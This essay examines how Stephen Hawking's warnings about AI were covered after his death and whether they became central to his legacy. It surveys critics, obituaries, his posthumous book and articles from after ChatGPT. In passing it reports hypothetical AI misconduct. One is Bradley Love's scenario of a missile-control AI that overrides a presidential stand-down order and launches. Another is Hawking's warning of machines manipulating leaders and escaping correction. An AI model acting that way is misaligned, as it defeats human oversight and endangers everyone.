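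In the month Hawking died, two technology writers tried to correct the coverage of his views. In VentureBeat's AI newsletter, Frank worried that people would "only remember which side he was on". Frank quoted Hawking's anthill comparison and his advice about timing, and explained that he feared "radically indifferent" machines, not malicious ones. In the magazine Factor, Ingham wrote that the headlines had been full of doom but that Hawking was "balanced about its risks and rewards".

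Frank's correction is better than Ingham's because it keeps the warning and gives the reason for it. Ingham relied on the Lisbon speech, in which Hawking called himself an optimist, and the article makes him seem a little too cheerful. In "Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?", the AI chapter of his last book, Hawking mentions people who believe that humans can control the pace of technology and that AI will solve many of the world's problems. He wrote that he was "not so sure", although he was well known as an optimist about the human race.

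### Why listen to a cosmologist?

Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, told the BBC that Hawking's comments attracted "exaggerated attention" even on subjects outside his expertise, such as intelligent machines. But Rees had signed the January 2015 letter too, and according to Gizmodo both men sat on the Future of Life Institute's scientific advisory board. Rees was objecting to the attention Hawking received, and evidently thought the subject itself deserved research.

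Bradley Love's criticism went further than the line about "fanciful killer AI robots" that the BBC quoted after Hawking's 2014 warning. Love wrote that line in response to the 2016 Cambridge speech, in The Conversation's *Will AI spell the end of humanity*. Love argued that recent successes such as the victory at Go came from applying more data and faster computers to refinements of ideas from the 1980s. Love added that talk of doom flattered technology leaders and attracted generous research funding.

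Neither point is strong evidence against his warnings. Hawking was talking about AI that nobody had built yet, and more data and faster computers can make systems based on an old idea much more capable. A warning can also be true even if someone gets a grant because of it.

On the machines themselves, Love was closer to Hawking than the BBC's quotation suggests. Love expected AI to go wrong through "incompetence rather than malice" and, like Hawking, worried about jobs. As an example of incompetence, Love imagined an AI in charge of America's nuclear missiles during the Cold War that mistakes a reactor accident for a Soviet attack. The president orders it to stand down, but the AI takes the president's shaky voice as a sign of coercion and launches, which ends humanity. Hawking instead feared a machine that is too good at its job, but people could reasonably worry about both.

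Doubts about Hawking's expertise don't refute his argument, which didn't originate with him. In *Is Stephen Hawking right?*, Dowe (2014) traced a version of it to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, who wrote in 1967 that very intelligent machines were not a near prospect, but that the dangers were "very serious" and people should think about them beforehand. Solomonoff expected the change to be sudden. He thought people would go from having no practical experience of serious machine intelligence to having a very intelligent machine in perhaps a month.

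That reply holds only for readers who saw the argument. Anyone who read just the words "could spell the end of the human race" had no reasoning to judge, only Hawking's name, so Rees's complaint applies most strongly to the short quotations.

AI researchers' signatures on the January letter help Hawking's case, but less than their number suggests. The letter refers to "potential pitfalls" and never mentions extinction, so a researcher could sign it and still think the BBC sentence was nonsense. Russell's support counts for more, because the article he wrote with Hawking says that AI might be the last event in human history.

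The outlets that printed the sentence quoted Hawking correctly, and he seems to have held the view until he died. The book chapter, published in October 2018, repeats the reasoning from the BBC interview almost word for word.

The book needs some care as evidence, however. Tatu, in *Parting Shots*, cites Lucy Hawking's account that her father worked on it in his last year to bring his recent writings together, and Millard (2018), in *Stephen Hawking's final book offers brief answers to big questions*, reported that his children helped to complete it after his death. The chapter reuses whole passages from the Independent article, the January letter and the Reddit answers. It also has Hawking say he fears "the consequences of creating something that can match or surpass humans". The extract in Payne (2014), *Hawking*, shows that this was originally the BBC reporter's paraphrase. The chapter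 says automation may bring "both great prosperity and equality", the reverse of the trend he described on Reddit. The *Wired* interview is better evidence of what he thought near the end, because he gave it himself, only months before he died.

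## Did the coverage make AI central to how Hawking is remembered?

On the day Hawking died, *These were Stephen Hawking's most dire predictions for the future of mankind*, an article republished by the World Economic Forum, suggested that his "paranoia about the future of humanity" may prove to be one of the most lasting parts of his legacy. AI comes first among the article's three subjects, ahead of self-destruction and the colonisation of other planets, but takes up only about 90 of its roughly 600 words, so the prediction was about Hawking's fears in general.

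It's a short step from there to saying that the coverage made AI central to his legacy, but that runs together three claims which need different evidence:

- **AI became part of his public reputation.** For this, it's enough that writers treated the warnings as something he was known for.
- **AI became central to his reputation.** People summing up his life, without anyone raising AI, would have to mention it alongside black holes, *A Brief History of Time* and his illness. A survey would be the best test.
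- **The coverage of March 2018 caused this.** His reputation would have to change after that month, and for reasons other than earlier headlines or later advances in AI.

### What people already knew

AI was part of Hawking's reputation well before he died. When his Reddit answers appeared in October 2015, Tegmark wrote that they were "all over today's world news", naming MSNBC, the Huffington Post, The Independent and Time. A year later The Conversation reported that Hawking had "reiterated his concerns" about AI, as if readers already knew of them.

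The World Economic Forum had itself been publishing his warnings for years. Its site ran a summary of the Reddit answers in October 2015 and, four months before his death, published *Stephen Hawking warns AI could replace humanity* (Galeon, 2017). That headline would have fitted easily into the coverage of March 2018.

Writers disagreed about what Hawking would be remembered for. International Business Times called him "perhaps, most notorious" for his bold predictions, especially about AI, space and the end of the human race. *The apocalypse according to Stephen Hawking* (2018), in the Central American University magazine Envío, counted his dire warnings among his "multiple legacies". But *Stephen Hawking Had a Penchant for Doomsday Fearmongering* (2018), in The Federalist, expressed regret that Hawking had played on "science-fiction fears" and predicted that people would remember his science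 and his gift for explaining it.

Commentators disagreed about how much attention the warnings had received. Two months after Hawking's death, Suchetana (2018) wrote in *Apocalypse Imminent* that the scientific community had revisited his achievements and convictions but paid "not much attention" to his conclusions about AI.

### Physicists and biographers

Suchetana was right about the physicists. *Physics Today* asked Hawking's colleagues for their memories instead of having one person write an obituary, and thirteen contributed to *Stephen Hawking (1942–2018)*. None of them mentions his views on AI. John Preskill remembered winning a baseball encyclopedia from Hawking in a bet about black holes. William Unruh remembered Hawking in hospital, newly unable to speak, blowing spit bubbles to amuse a small child.

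Two of the thirteen came close to mentioning Hawking's AI warnings. Christophe Galfard wrote that Hawking "reached, and warned", but didn't say what he warned about. Andrew Strominger brought up Moore's law, the basis of Hawking's forecast about AI, but used it to calculate that in about three centuries computer chips would have to be black holes to hold all their data.

Don Page, who had lived with the Hawkings as a young researcher, wrote the magazine's formal obituary that August and left AI out too. Although newspapers quoted Hawking's AI warnings, his research was still mostly about black holes. Page noted that five of his last six academic papers dealt with what happens to information that falls into one.

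The Royal Society's memoir by Carr and colleagues has fifteen sections but comments on AI in only half a sentence, which says that Hawking attracted "exaggerated attention" on subjects such as aliens and intelligent machines. Eight physicists are listed as authors, but the complaint may be Martin Rees's alone. Rees, who edited the memoir with Malcolm Longair, had said almost the same thing to the BBC, and Prospect's *The mind of God?* (2021) credits the sentence to him. The memoir also describes Hawking's "powerful message for humanity", which is about taking a cosmic perspective and looking after the planet rather than AI.

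This isn't much evidence of how the public remembers Hawking, because physicists writing for other physicists would probably leave AI out even if everyone else remembered him mainly for his warnings about it.

The *Biography* on Stephen Hawking's website is a better test, because it covers his public life at length. It describes his zero-gravity flight, his part in the opening of the 2012 Paralympics, and the party he held for time travellers, sending the invitations afterwards. For 2014 it includes a paper on black holes and the film about his life, and for 2017 a birthday conference, another paper and a speech at the Cambridge Union. It doesn't mention AI, even though it covers the years of the BBC interview, the open letters and the Lisbon speech. An official biography records what its writers wanted to celebrate, though, and the public may remember something else.

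Science writer Charles Seife's critical biography *Hawking Hawking* (2021) tells Hawking's life story backwards from the funeral, so readers reach the years of the AI warnings early. James Gleick's review in The New York Review of Books (2021) quotes Seife's view that physics gave Hawking no "special insight into the nature of artificial intelligence", or into space travel or aliens, and that he spoke about them "as if he were representing scientific consensus". The criticism about consensus is a little unfair on AI, since Hawking had told Reddit users that researchers had no consensus about when human-level AI would arrive.

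Prospect's reviewer called his remarks on AI "often banal" and said it was taboo to point this out. Like Seife, the reviewer listed AI, space travel and alien life as subjects Hawking talked about outside his field. Wolfe (2021), in *Stephen Hawking, human*, asked how we should remember him and decided that he was at once a cosmologist, a populariser of science, a favourite of the media and a famous wheelchair user, a list that did not include AI.

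These reviews are stronger evidence than the physicists' tributes because Seife's book is about Hawking's celebrity. If AI had become central to that celebrity by 2021, the reviewers would have had good reason to say so.

### The posthumous book

Hawking's last book, *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, came out in October 2018, and one of its ten chapters is about AI. His website says that people close to him wanted the book to let him "define his legacy", and that it has sold 2.5 million copies.

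Business Insider India's *Stephen Hawking feared intelligent machines could destroy humans with weapons* (2018) summarises the chapter, including the reasoning Hawking had used since 2014 and his warning that superhuman machines might take over financial markets, manipulate leaders, and subdue people with weapons "we cannot even understand". Hawking complained that researchers had done too little serious work on the problem, but thought awareness was growing in the technology industry.

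He also compared AI with fire, which people struggled to control until they invented the extinguisher. They could learn from their mistakes with fire, but with nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and strong AI, he wrote, "we should instead plan ahead", because we may get only one chance.

This argument depends on what the first serious failure looks like. If small accidents come first, people can learn from them, much as they did with fire, but they can't if the first failure is a machine that already outsmarts everyone who might correct it. Hawking doesn't need to be sure which will happen, because planning ahead makes sense as long as the second is a real possibility.

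Hawking wasn't asking people to give up on AI. "We must not fear change," he wrote. *Book Recommendation*, a blog post by Tony, quotes a passage from a later chapter in which Hawking sees two options for humanity: finding other planets to live on, and "the positive use of artificial intelligence to improve our world".

Several of the first reports on the book led with topics other than AI. *Stephen Hawking feared race of 'superhumans' able to manipulate their own DNA* (Stanley-Becker, 2018), in the Washington Post, covered Hawking's fear that rich people would genetically engineer their children. *'Self-Designed Evolution.' Stephen Hawking Feared the Rise of Genetically Modified Superhumans* (Reisinger, 2018), in Fortune, covered the same passage, from an extract in the Sunday Times. Millard's AFP report opened with God and time travel. A review on Michigan Public's site (2018) mentions AI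 at the end of a long list of topics, just after aliens.

The extract probably shaped these first headlines. *The hawking of Stephen* (Brooks, 2018) reports that the publisher made the book available to reviewers only days before the launch. Even the publicity didn't emphasize AI. The book's blurb on Stephen Hawking's website lists seven of the questions, but not the one about AI.

Some commentators did treat the book as an AI warning and exaggerated it. The Washington Times (2018) summed up its message as "artificially intelligent beings will soon rule". Knowles announced an "imminent cyborg apocalypse" in *Stephen Hawking Warns Of Killer Cyborgs From Beyond The Grave*. Hawking's forecast allowed a hundred years, which is not imminent, and he wasn't describing cyborgs.

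Still, the Washington Times also quoted Hawking's line that the real risk "isn't malice, but competence", which most of the March coverage had left out.

Brooks called the observations on AI "curiously prosaic", but the publisher evidently thought they would sell. On 1 September 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, it issued *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?* as a short book that also included the essay on alien life. The volume was one of a series drawn from the original book, so it is weak evidence that AI had overtaken Hawking's other subjects.

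### After ChatGPT

Hawking's warnings became news again in 2023. That March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on building AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. An article on the Minster Community Post website began by saying that Hawking had been sounding the alarm "long before" they signed. This makes him sound more alone than he was, since his own chapter named both men among those who shared his concerns.

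The article's quotations came from the 2014 BBC interview, the 2017 Lisbon speech and the book. They included the book's prediction that machines might end up further above us in intelligence than we are above snails. In the BBC interview, Hawking had said that primitive forms of AI had proved very useful. The article changed this slightly to "proven powerful", which makes his praise sound more like a warning.

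On 1 May 2023 the New York Post ran a story about Hawking's "end of the human race" remark. The fact-checking site Snopes (2023) confirmed that he had said it, traced the words to the BBC interview, and also cited a CNBC report of the Lisbon speech. It mentioned these alongside the pause letter and Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google. Hinton and Hawking had both signed the January 2015 letter. Neither Snopes nor the Minster Community Post cited an obituary.

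Later articles repeated his old remarks, sometimes without making clear when he had made them. LADbible's *Stephen Hawking shared final warning for humanity shortly before he died* presents the BBC remark as his "final warning", though he made it more than three years before his death. In March 2018, headline writers had done the same with his Reddit comment.

BGR's *5 Ways Stephen Hawking Predicted The End Of The World Would Happen*, from 2026, is more useful as evidence of what people remember. It introduces Hawking as "primarily known for his work on black holes" and puts AI second of the five, after global warming. It quotes his "best or the worst thing" line and the one about a superintelligent AI whose goals "aren't aligned with ours", both of which he had used before he died.

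Even an article about Hawking's predictions, published eight years after his death and during an AI boom, presents him as a black hole physicist who also warned about AI. This suggests that AI is part of his reputation rather than central to it.

### What kept the warnings alive?

Most of what later writers quoted had already made headlines between 2014 and 2017. Those writers could easily find the BBC interview and the Lisbon speech online without an obituary. The book added some new passages and brought more publicity, although much of its wording on AI was old.

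Advances in AI explain the timing of the 2023 articles. They are about the pause letter and ChatGPT, and they present Hawking as someone who had foreseen the problem.

The death coverage probably reinforced a reputation that Hawking already had, and it's hard to find anything that depended on it. The 2023 articles were responding to ChatGPT and the pause letter, and they could have appeared with the same quotations even if every outlet had ignored AI in the week he died. The coverage may still have had more influence than the citations suggest, because a journalist who read the BBC sentence in March 2018 could have remembered it five years later, looked up the interview and cited only that.

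Hawking's death also turned a book assembled partly from old speeches into his final statement, and it let headline writers present a remark from 2014 as a final warning. They could have done this whether or not his obituaries had mentioned AI.

No published figures seem to compare how often people searched for, cited or shared his AI warnings before and after March 2018. Snopes gave no count of how far the quotation had spread. The book that sold 2.5 million copies has nine chapters besides the one on AI, and the Reddit answer that people shared widely in the week he died was about the distribution of wealth. Monthly search data would help, especially if it compared searches for Hawking and AI with those for Hawking and black holes. A lasting jump in March 2018 would support the claim that the coverage changed his reputation, while a brief spike followed by a second rise in 2023 would suggest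 that ChatGPT was the cause.
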